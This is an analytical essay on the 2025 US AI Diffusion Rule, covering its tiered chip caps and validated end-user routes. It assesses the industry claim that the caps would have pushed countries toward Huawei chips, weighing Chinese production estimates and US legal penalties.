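# The claim that the Biden AI Diffusion Rule would push countries toward Chinese chips

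## What the rule would have limited, and for whom

The Diffusion Rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was a US export regulation on advanced AI chips and the trained parameters of some AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued it in January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule would have capped how much computing power most countries could import in US chips. Critics, including Microsoft and Nvidia, objected that countries short of American chips would buy Chinese ones, chiefly from Huawei. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, so no country reached its cap. Whether the critics were right depends first on how low the caps were and which countries they applied to.

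### Chips, licences and the case for a worldwide rule

An advanced AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Developers use them to train a model, which means adjusting its numerical parameters ("weights") until its outputs become useful, and later to run the finished model for users. BIS worried mainly about training, which for the largest models takes thousands of chips working together in one cluster for months.

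An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled product to a particular buyer. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, US law lets the Commerce Department keep a list of controlled items and require a licence to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them to a new owner within a country. The outcome of an application depends largely on the policy under which officials review it. They normally grant the licence under a "presumption of approval" and refuse it under a "policy of denial". US control also extends to chips that never enter the United States. A Taiwanese company makes most of Nvidia's chips using US technology, and the US government claims jurisdiction on that ground.

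Until 2025 these controls covered only part of the world. BIS began in October 2022 with China and certain organisations on its Entity List, a US register of restricted foreign parties. A year later it extended the licence requirement to a longer list of countries that included the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. Buyers in Malaysia, India, Poland or Switzerland generally needed no licence unless they belonged to a Chinese company. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Harithas (2025) describes a change from simple restrictions on China and a handful of countries to a framework that also governs where buyers may deploy chips and under what security.

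In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave diversion, the onward movement of US chips to China, as one of its reasons for the rule. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips they could not lawfully get at home. A licence requirement everywhere would let officials see who was buying and where the chips went.

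The other reason concerned the location of the biggest data centres. Anyone who steals a model's weights can instantly copy the model anywhere. Only a large cluster can train a leading model, so BIS reasoned that by steering large clusters to low-risk countries, it could also influence where the most powerful models were trained. The rule put no new restriction on using an American model over the internet, so a country short of chips could still have used American models running on someone else's computers.

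The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet that accompanied the rule, calls it essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails". The rule's critics shared this goal but disagreed with the administration about whether caps would achieve it.

### Three groups of countries

The rule divided the world into three groups, which lawyers and journalists soon called tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies: Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments had measures against diversion and whose companies would, in its judgment, use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests. A company whose headquarters and data centre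 were both in Tier 1 could generally buy chips without a licence or a cap once it had certified that it would not pass them on.

Tier 3 consisted of the countries on the US arms embargo list, including China and Russia, plus Macau. BIS left its strict rules for them unchanged.

Tier 2 covered every country outside the other two tiers, according to Perkins Coie's legal summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It therefore included the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Egypt, India, Poland and Switzerland, as well as 17 of the 27 European Union members. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts about 120 capped countries, but subtracting the countries in the other two tiers from UN membership gives closer to 150.

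### How a chip could reach a Tier 2 country

BIS stated its limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). That is more than three times the 4,800 at which the control applied to chips of any size. The White House fact sheet gives the limits in "advanced GPUs", and dividing the official limits by its round numbers gives about 15,800 TPP per GPU each time, so its unit was evidently the H100.

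The easiest route was a small order, which needed no licence. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP this way in a calendar year, about 1,700 H100s. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not get more by ordering through subsidiaries. The seller also had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. These orders did not count toward a country's cap, because BIS counted only licensed chips.

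Larger orders needed a licence and were subject to a country cap. Each Tier 2 country had an allocation of 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. Officials would presume approval up to that figure and refuse applications beyond it. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count, and a chip that failed or left the country freed its share of the allocation for another. A government could double the cap by giving the US government assurances on export controls and technology security. No government had done so when the rule came out, and the list of countries with the higher cap is blank in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive's copy of the regulation.

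According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), any amount licensed to a company without special status would count against the host country's cap. A local start-up and a foreign cloud company could thus have competed for the same 50,000 chips.

Companies with special status were validated end users, which BIS had approved in advance to run data centres with controlled chips. The national version of this status was also open to companies from Tier 2. It covered one country at a time and had its own allowance, which rose from 633 million TPP (40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 1.58 billion by the end of that year, 4.27 billion by the end of 2026 and 5.06 billion (320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS had estimated how large a cluster the most advanced model of each period would need, and set the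 allowance about 12 months behind that estimate. Several companies with national status could operate in one country, each with a full allowance, and none of their chips counted toward the cap.

The universal version was for companies based in Tier 1, in practice mainly the big American cloud providers. One approval would have let them build in any country outside Tier 3. A universal validated end user could place at most 7% of its total AI computing power in any single Tier 2 country and 25% in all of them together, and an American one also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company that owned the equivalent of two million H100s could have put up to 140,000 in the UAE and 500,000 across all of Tier 2, again without any of them counting against a country's cap.

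| Route into a Tier 2 country | Limit in TPP | In H100s | In B200s | Counts toward the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 | No |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 | Yes |
| The same, after an agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 | Yes |
| National validated end user, per company per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 141,000 | No |
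| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's total per country, 25% across Tier 2 | varies | varies | No |

The B200 column shows that a fixed cap allows fewer chips as chips improve. The B200, from the Nvidia generation that followed the H100's, performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. The country cap of 790 million TPP would therefore have allowed just under 22,000 B200s, less than half the number of H100s. The total computing power would have been the same with either chip, but it would have fallen behind what leading developers were using. BIS itself noted that these developers were multiplying the scale of their training several times over each year, while a Tier 2 country's allocation would have had to last three years.

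TPP also does not measure memory. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has more and faster memory, which speeds up many AI tasks, but the cap would have allowed as many H200s as H100s.

### The price of validated status

The two validated routes were by far the widest, but companies had to meet conditions to use them. A company had to protect its data centres to the standard the US government sets for its own most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, report its chips to BIS twice a year and have no ties to the Chinese military. It also had to show that it had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on advanced AI chips from China and on equipment that US telecoms regulators list as a security risk, including Huawei's.

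This last condition gave some buyers a reason to avoid Chinese chips. A Gulf or Indian company that hoped for 320,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia would have put that at risk by building on Huawei's Ascend line. The condition gave no such reason to a buyer that BIS would never have approved, or one unwilling to share its records with a foreign government. Those buyers would have found a Chinese supplier more attractive once the country cap was reached.

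It is hard to say how many companies would have qualified, because the regulation is inconsistent about what the host government must do. Under its main section, Washington "may" seek assurances from that government before approving a national validated end user, but the annexed guidelines require an arrangement between the two governments. On the stricter reading, a government that refused to sign anything with Washington would have kept its cap at 50,000 and also shut its own companies out of the largest allowance.

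### Which buyers the caps would have bound

A Gulf state that wanted 500,000 B200s by the end of 2027 would have needed 18 billion TPP, or nearly 23 times the ordinary country cap. Even a doubled cap would have covered less than a tenth of that. One national validated end user would have added 28%, and three would have brought the total to about 93%. An American cloud company with universal status could have supplied the rest if it owned the equivalent of roughly 490,000 B200s worldwide. The plan was therefore possible on paper, but it required an agreement with Washington and four separate approvals, and the schedule of allowances would have delayed most of the chips until 2026 and 2027.

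The rule would have limited some Gulf ambitions more strictly. Without further permission, a validated end user could not have trained the most advanced closed models (those that took more than 10²⁶ operations and surpassed the best openly published model) in a Tier 2 country. That would have been acceptable to a state that wanted chips to serve AI to its region, but not to one that wanted to build its own leading model domestically. A non-American supplier would have appealed most to the second kind of state.

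The rule would hardly have affected small buyers. An Egyptian university, a Polish hospital group or a Swiss start-up could have ordered 1,700 H100s a year with little more than a certificate. The White House says that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were of this size. But we can infer little from this about the share of chips that went to small buyers, because one order for 100,000 chips is larger than a hundred orders for 900 combined.

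India and Malaysia fall in between, and the rule's effect on them would have depended on who owned the data centres. If American cloud companies with universal status built them, the country cap would have stayed almost unused. If local companies built them, they would have quickly used up the cap of 50,000 H100s, and the larger companies would have had to seek national status. The uniform cap was crudest here, since India received the same allocation as Switzerland despite having about 160 times as many people. Poland and Switzerland had faced no cap before, but the new one would have mattered only if someone without validated status meant to build a very large data centre there.

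### From publication to removal

BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025, and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it two days later. Most requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, and some of the security standards from 15 January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that on 13 May 2025 BIS announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

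The announcement did not repeal the regulation, which stayed on the books for another 18 months. As the law firm Pillsbury observed, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it. BIS sent a final rule rescinding parts of the regulation to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but withdrew that final rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in a document that also imposed new licence requirements on Malaysia and four other countries. BIS kept an exception for companies that make or store chips on their way to other customers, and it kept worldwide US jurisdiction over chips made abroad with American technology.

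## Who made the claim and how the argument runs

Critics predicted that the Diffusion Rule would help Chinese chipmakers before BIS had published it. Oracle, an American cloud computing company, learned what was in the draft in late 2024, and its executive vice president, Ken Glueck, criticized it in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024). He objected most to the country caps, which he thought made sense only if nobody outside the United States sold AI chips. Chinese companies did sell them, and Glueck expected them to make up for slower chips by installing more, with Beijing covering part of the cost. He suggested renaming the rule a framework "for the Advancement of Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, and SMIC" (SMIC is China's largest contract chipmaker).

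On 5 January 2025, Glueck (2025) claimed in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the rule would shrink American firms' global chip market by 80% and hand it to the Chinese. He showed no calculation, and the figure is hard to reconstruct because the final rule hardly limited sales in Tier 1, which included the United States.

Nvidia made the argument once, shortly before the rule came out, when its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, told the press that country caps would end up "pushing the world to alternative technologies". HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions* reprinted the statement. In Nvidia's formal response of 13 January, Finkle complained of government overreach and warned that America would squander its technological advantage, but he did not predict that buyers would turn to Chinese chips. Other objectors were vaguer. The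 Semiconductor Industry Association said the rule ceded strategic markets, according to Fortune (2025). Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned that the administration risked alienating partners and strengthening China's position, as quoted in TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash*.

### What Microsoft asked for

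Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, made the case to the new administration on 27 February 2025. In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race*, he named nine friendly countries that the rule had put in Tier 2, including Switzerland, Poland, India and the UAE. He wrote that customers there now worried about running short of American AI technology, and that they would look elsewhere and the rule would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". Glueck's December essay had still listed Poland and Switzerland among the trusted allies.

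Smith wanted to keep much of the rule. He asked the administration to abolish the quantitative caps and to stop placing friendly countries in a second tier. He also asked it to keep the security standards for data centres, the safeguards against diversion and the restrictions on how customers could use AI, and to give the Commerce Department enough resources to apply them. He repeated the request in his written testimony to the Senate on 8 May (Smith (2025), in *Winning the AI race*). Smith therefore used the substitution argument only against the caps, and a government could have accepted it and still required licences and inspections everywhere.

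### Huang, Sacks and the end of the rule

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took up the argument that spring. On 30 April he told reporters in Washington that China was "right behind us" and that Huawei had made enormous progress, according to NTD's *US Issues Huawei Chips Warning, Signaling New AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Three weeks later, at a trade fair in Taipei, he said that the rule was based on the assumption that the United States was the only provider of AI, but that "somebody else is more than happy to provide it" (transcript in Tom's Hardware's *"Export control was a failure"*, 2025).

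Huang's main concern, though, was China itself. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), the interviewer Ben Thompson suggested that ending the rule had brought American policy halfway to where Nvidia wanted it. Huang replied that access to the Chinese market was 90% of the matter and agreed that only 10% was done. He feared that Chinese developers who could not get Nvidia's chips would build a rival platform at home and then spread it abroad. If he was right, lifting the caps on Tier 2 countries would have done little to keep Chinese chips out of them.

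David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X, "To win the AI race, the AI diffusion rule must go" (quoted in Klimasinska, 2025, *AI Diffusion Rule Must Go, Trump Administration Says*). In a speech in Riyadh on 13 May, he complained that the rule had restricted the spread of American technology and said that people had misunderstood the danger of diversion. Maccioni, Saba and colleagues, who reported the speech for Reuters, attribute the warning about Chinese chips to the industry and do not quote Sacks making it.

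Sacks made the claim himself a week later, after President Trump had announced large AI deals in the Gulf. In Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, the interviewer asked him whether those deals might give China a back door to American technology. Sacks answered that rejecting the Gulf states would "drive them into the arms of China" and create "a Huawei Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. But the Diffusion Rule would not have rejected them, since they could still have obtained chips through capped allocations and approved companies. Sacks compared the deals with no chips at all, so his argument cannot show that the Gulf needed as many chips as the deals promised.

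In July Sacks used similar reasoning to defend the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had weakened the chip to meet export limits, but the administration had restricted it in April anyway. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025), Sacks said that the sales would "deprive Huawei" and blunt its efforts to win more of the global market. Smith had wanted American chips to go to friends and had supported strict rules to keep them out of China, but an argument for taking customers from Huawei seems to apply to customers anywhere. Oracle still makes a version of the argument. In *How we win*, Glueck (2026) warns that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to chips used over the internet, would put the United States on a path to second place.

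### The reasons BIS gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two reasons for ending the rule: its requirements would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, and they would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". An offended government might well become readier to buy from China, but BIS did not make that argument in the announcement. Sacks, too, sometimes criticized the harm to relations without adding that it would help China. "Do we have to alienate everybody?" he asked in July, in remarks about the Gulf reported by The National (2025).

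In the same announcement, BIS issued guidance on the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models that US officials suspected Huawei had developed in violation of export controls. The warning suggests that BIS thought companies might otherwise buy Ascend chips. It also gave buyers a legal reason to avoid them, with or without the caps.

### What the speakers stood to gain

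Most of these people had an interest in the policy they recommended. Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States and made 17% of its revenue in China. It also lost $4.5 billion on inventory because of the H20 restrictions, according to *Nvidia's CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion* (Sternlicht, 2025). Microsoft had data centres in Tier 2 countries and was working with Gulf and American investors to raise up to $100 billion for AI infrastructure. Oracle rented out chips around the world. Sacks was defending his own government's deals. The AI developer Anthropic, which urged the administration to keep the rule, also had an interest, because it competes with Chinese developers who want more chips.

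These companies would probably have said much the same whether or not it was true, so their predictions are weak evidence by themselves. But the predictions could still be correct even though the companies stood to profit from them. Microsoft was well placed to know what worried its customers in Warsaw, and readers can check how many chips Huawei makes without relying on Nvidia.

### Four links

Put together from these statements, the argument runs as follows:

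1. The caps leave buyers in Tier 2 countries short of American chips, or unsure whether they will get enough in future.
2. Those buyers look for another supplier.
3. Chinese companies can supply chips that are good enough, in large enough numbers.
4. The first purchases tie the buyers to Chinese technology for years.

The caps would cause a lasting shift to China only if all four links hold. If each link has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is about 41% (0.8⁴).

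Smith relied mainly on buyers' doubts about future supply, rather than on an actual shortage. He told senators, in the hearing printed as *Senate Hearing 119-143*, that the caps had sent 120 nations the message that they "could not necessarily count on us" for AI. His evidence was what customers had told Microsoft, though he named none of them. The argument is plausible, since doubt can influence a buyer long before a shortage does. A government planning a data centre in 2025 would have wanted chips for it well into the 2030s, but the rule's allocations ran only to the end of 2027. The doubt had not stopped Microsoft from investing, however. The week before his February post, Smith announced in Warsaw a $700 million expansion of the company's data centres in Poland.

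An actual shortage is harder to establish, because approved companies could have brought in far more chips than the country caps allowed. But Glueck argued that hardly any commercial data centres met the security standard for approval, that meeting it would change the economics of building them, and that many countries would refuse the conditions. Smith, whose company would have been one of the main users of this route, agreed with the strict requirements and wanted to keep them. If Glueck was right about the cost, Smith's version of the rule would still have left some of the shortage.

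The argument that restricted countries would look elsewhere for chips rested mostly on general reasoning about customers. Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, told the same hearing that countries that found American technology hard to obtain would "choose what is available". Michael Intrator, who runs the cloud company CoreWeave, thought they would take something "suboptimal" over nothing. Both are probably right about a buyer with no other choice, but a Tier 2 buyer at its cap would have had several other options, such as renting American chips in another country, seeking approved status, or pressing its government to sign the agreement that doubled the cap. Smith's partial reply, in his post, is that local businesses need computing nearby so that AI services respond quickly. That matters for some uses, but much less for training a model, which can take months wherever the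 chips are.

Some buyers might also have replaced American software but kept their American chips. Harithas points out that the rule exempted openly published models from its controls, which gave Tier 2 countries a reason to build on open models, many of them Chinese. A company in Jakarta could run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips, so growth in the use of Chinese models would not show that anyone had bought from Huawei.

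**Chinese supply.** Glueck cited press reports about a new Huawei chip and a $48 billion Chinese fund for the chip industry. Smith told the Senate there were "early signs" that China was offering developing countries subsidised access to "scarce chips" and promising to build them data centres. He didn't name any of the countries, and his description of the chips as scarce somewhat weakens the case that China could supply them. He also predicted that Beijing would struggle to match the scale of American private investment.

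Huang offered the only market data, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years. The drop shows that Chinese companies could sell AI chips at home, where Washington had restricted Nvidia's best products and Beijing was supporting local ones. It is weak evidence about Poland or India, where neither condition held. BIS also may not have assumed, as Huang claimed, that the United States was the only supplier, since the rule required approved companies to end their dependence on Chinese AI chips, which would have been unnecessary if nobody could buy any.

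Smith's evidence for lock-in was Huawei's earlier success in telecoms equipment. Huang explained how lock-in works: when more chips of one kind are in use, more developers write software for them, and better software leads more people to buy the chips. He explains Nvidia's own success this way, and it is a good reason to expect early purchases to matter. But it also makes the argument's second link less likely, because developers outside China overwhelmingly used Nvidia's software in 2025. A buyer that switched to Ascend would have had to give up much of what made its existing systems useful.

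Lock-in may not extend far beyond the chips. Senator Andy Kim asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether countries that built on American infrastructure would then use American applications. Altman thought they would be "marginally more likely" to.

### Exploring Chinese options, or buying Chinese chips

The speakers often moved between a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that capped countries would have explored Chinese options, for example by inviting Huawei to bid or testing a few of its servers. The strong claim is that they would have bought Chinese chips in volume. Smith made both within two sentences of his February post, writing first that the rule would "encourage" countries to look elsewhere and then that they would be "forced" to turn to China. By May he was more careful, telling the Senate that the caps were "potentially" benefiting China's AI sector. Glueck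 and Sacks made the strong claim, while Su and Intrator spoke only of what buyers would do if they could not get American chips.

Much of the evidence supports only the weak claim. According to Semafor's *Microsoft calls US chip curbs a 'strategic misstep' in global AI race* (2025), Smith also wrote that Beijing was using the rule to tell countries that they could not rely on the United States. China may well have made that pitch, but that doesn't show that any country bought Chinese chips as a result. A government could have asked Huawei for an offer to get better terms from Washington, and ended up with more American chips than before.

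The strong claim depends on quantities, but the only one the speakers gave was Glueck's unexplained 80%. A country that had used up its cap and wanted to buy the same amount of computing power from China would have needed chips equivalent to 50,000 H100s. For ten countries to do this by the end of 2027, Chinese companies would have had to export the equivalent of 500,000 H100s.

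## Whether China could have supplied the chips

On 12 June 2025, a month after the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year and that "most or all" of them would go to companies in China, according to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Three weeks earlier, Sacks had warned of a "Huawei Belt and Road". Kessler also cautioned that China was investing huge amounts in production and "catching up quickly".

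### How many chips Huawei made

Other estimates for 2025 are higher. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, puts the figure at 800,000, compared with 4.5 million chips that Nvidia sold. Sources differ on what the research firm SemiAnalysis projected. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* gives its projection as 805,000, while McGuire reads the firm as expecting only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips.

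Some of this disagreement may come from counting different things. Kessler spoke of production capacity, which might leave out chips that Huawei assembled from parts it already had. Other figures count dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and each 910C contains two. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* describes an early plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 910Cs.

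Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's chips would have just under 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Other Chinese chipmakers add little. McGuire calculates that 300,000 chips from Cambricon, one of Huawei's main domestic rivals, would have only 12% of the computing power of 800,000 Huawei 910Cs.

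### Chipmaking tools and memory

Huawei designs its chips but relies mainly on SMIC to make them, and export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC therefore has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and costlier. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips, according to Epoch AI. SMIC also has to discard a larger share of its chips as faulty. JP Morgan estimates that turning a blank wafer into finished Ascend chips, Huawei's AI processors, takes about eight months, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

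Memory has since become the tighter limit. AI chips need a constant supply of data, which the best ones get from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies right beside the processor. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity by the end of 2025 to no longer be the bottleneck. But China's main memory maker, CXMT, had barely begun to produce HBM.

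Huawei relied largely on foreign parts in 2025. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how a Chinese proxy company obtained about three million dies for Huawei from TSMC, in breach of export controls. RAND estimates their combined computing power at about a million H100s, or 20 times the ordinary country cap. Chinese companies had also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 restrictions. Epoch AI expects both stocks to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips it forecasts for that year, only about 240,000 would use Chinese HBM. Half would use a slower kind of memory, and the rest would depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

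The higher estimates for 2025 therefore do not show how many chips China could have kept supplying through 2027. If a government had signed a contract with Huawei in 2025, its later deliveries would have depended on factories that had not yet proved they could make the parts.

### Chinese buyers came first

*Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that Chinese customers had taken all the available 910Cs and still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. Huawei was exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but in September it shelved its global rollout because demand at home exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

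Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Ascend production was still far from meeting Chinese demand and that the company had no plans for now to expand fully abroad, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026; roughly, "Not Enough Huawei AI Chips to Sell"). He told suppliers to be quicker and make more. Quoted prices for the 950DT, one of Huawei's newest chips, had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, mainly because memory cost more.

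These statements date from a period without caps. With caps, more foreign buyers would have approached Huawei, and some might have offered higher prices. But Huawei had no idle stock, so every exported chip would have meant one fewer for Chinese developers. Beijing could have ordered Huawei to export anyway, but it would have had to put foreign customers ahead of its own AI companies, which were already short of computing power.

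US policy toward China affects this choice. Chinese companies want Ascends partly because they cannot freely buy Nvidia's chips, and McGuire argues that large H200 sales to China would let the country export its own chips without slowing construction at home. That is a problem for Sacks's defence of H20 sales to China, since Huawei could offer the Gulf any chips it could not sell at home. But few H200s had reached China by mid-2026, and sales of them there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July.

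### Ascend and Nvidia compared

The 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has about 80% of the total processing performance (TPP) of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Researchers at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek found that in practice the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100.

Huawei's 950 series, new in 2026, has a lower TPP than its predecessor. Each chip performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, half the H100's rate. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is that Huawei switched to smaller dies, because fewer of them come out of SMIC's production defective. The series has two versions with different memory. The 950PR can move 1.6 terabytes of data a second, half as much as the 910C, and suits the first stage of answering a user, when a model processes the whole prompt at once. The 950DT can move 4 terabytes a second, slightly more than an H100, and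 suits the second stage, when the model generates its answer piece by piece and has to reload its weights for each piece.

Nvidia's B300, which was selling in volume in 2026, has 8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and is nearly seven times as fast as either Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI expects the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei's next chip, the 960, is the first Ascend that should beat the H200. Huawei had scheduled it for the end of 2027, but AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the first quarter of that year for one version and the third for the other.

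Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips so closely that they can work almost as one machine, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in such systems.

Software is a bigger obstacle for a foreign buyer used to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei engineers sent to help, and went back to Nvidia. A ministry or telecoms company in a Tier 2 country would have had less expertise than DeepSeek and probably less help from Huawei. Running finished models would have been easier, and DeepSeek has since released tools that let developers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Huawei chips.

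### Replacing one country's allocation

Suppose that a Tier 2 country had used up its cap of 50,000 H100s and wanted the same amount of computing power again from Huawei. At 80% of an H100's TPP, it would have needed 62,500 910Cs (50,000 ÷ 0.8), or about 163 CloudMatrix systems. At the 60% that DeepSeek found in practice, it would have needed about 83,300 chips. The share of Huawei's 2025 output depends on whose estimate is right:

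| Estimate of Huawei's 2025 output | Share needed at 80% of an H100 | Share needed at 60% of an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (Kessler) | 31% | 42% |
| 400,000 (McGuire's middle case) | 16% | 21% |
| 800,000 (Epoch AI) | 8% | 10% |

The share based on the largest estimate, Epoch AI's 800,000 chips, is somewhat too low because that total includes some weaker 910Bs. The cap also covered three years, so a buyer could have spread out its orders, which makes all of these shares too high in that respect.

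If ten countries had switched to Huawei, the three-year total would matter more. McGuire's middle case has Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, a million in 2026 and two million in 2027, which equals about two million H100s under his assumed mix of models. Ten countries that each replaced a full cap would have taken a quarter of that total, or an eighth in his high case, which has twice as many chips.

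So Huawei could have supplied one country, or even several, if Beijing had accepted having fewer chips at home, but it could not have met the largest orders. The Gulf state from the earlier example, which wanted 500,000 B200s by the end of 2027, would have needed about 1.4 million 910Cs instead, far more than Huawei made in 2025 on any of these estimates. In a similar comparison using a real order, McGuire finds that the 35,000 GB300s (units that combine Nvidia's newest processors) that Washington planned to sell to the UAE in 2025 had about half the computing power of Huawei's output that year, even on his high estimate of that output.

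A smaller export programme was more realistic. If Beijing had reserved 5% of Huawei's 2026 output for foreign customers, it could have supplied the equivalent of 44,000 H100s. That would have been enough for a national data centre in each of four or five countries, and Huawei could have used these centres to promote its chips. The exports would not have replaced Nvidia's chips in any country close to its cap.

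### The threat of American penalties

A buyer who found enough Ascend chips would still have faced a legal risk. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, BIS said that using the chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025). BIS soon reworded the statement to warn industry of the risks of using the chips, and its formal *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) likewise says that using them "risks violating" the controls.

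General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service a product subject to US controls if they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, those controls in connection with it. BIS reasons that Chinese designers probably used American software and their manufacturers used American tools, so somebody probably needed a US licence to send the design to the factory or the finished chip back to the designer. If nobody had that licence, everyone who later handles the chip, including a company in Kuala Lumpur with no American partner, risks penalties including fines, imprisonment and the loss of access to US exports.

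Under the changed wording, buyers could in theory avoid a violation by asking the supplier to confirm that the necessary licences existed. Huawei was unlikely to have them, and Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* concluded that the guidance still amounted to a ban for Americans and foreigners alike. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains that the prohibition depends on what a buyer knows, and that BIS had now told everyone, in the United States and abroad, that a violation was likely, so a buyer could no longer easily plead ignorance.

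BIS named the 910B, 910C and 910D, but it applied the same presumption to any Chinese chip above the control threshold, a TPP of 4,800. The 950 series, with a TPP of about 8,000, is therefore covered too. BIS promised not to pursue anyone who obtained a chip only to test what it could do. A government could therefore have tested an Ascend safely, but building a pilot data centre would have been much riskier.

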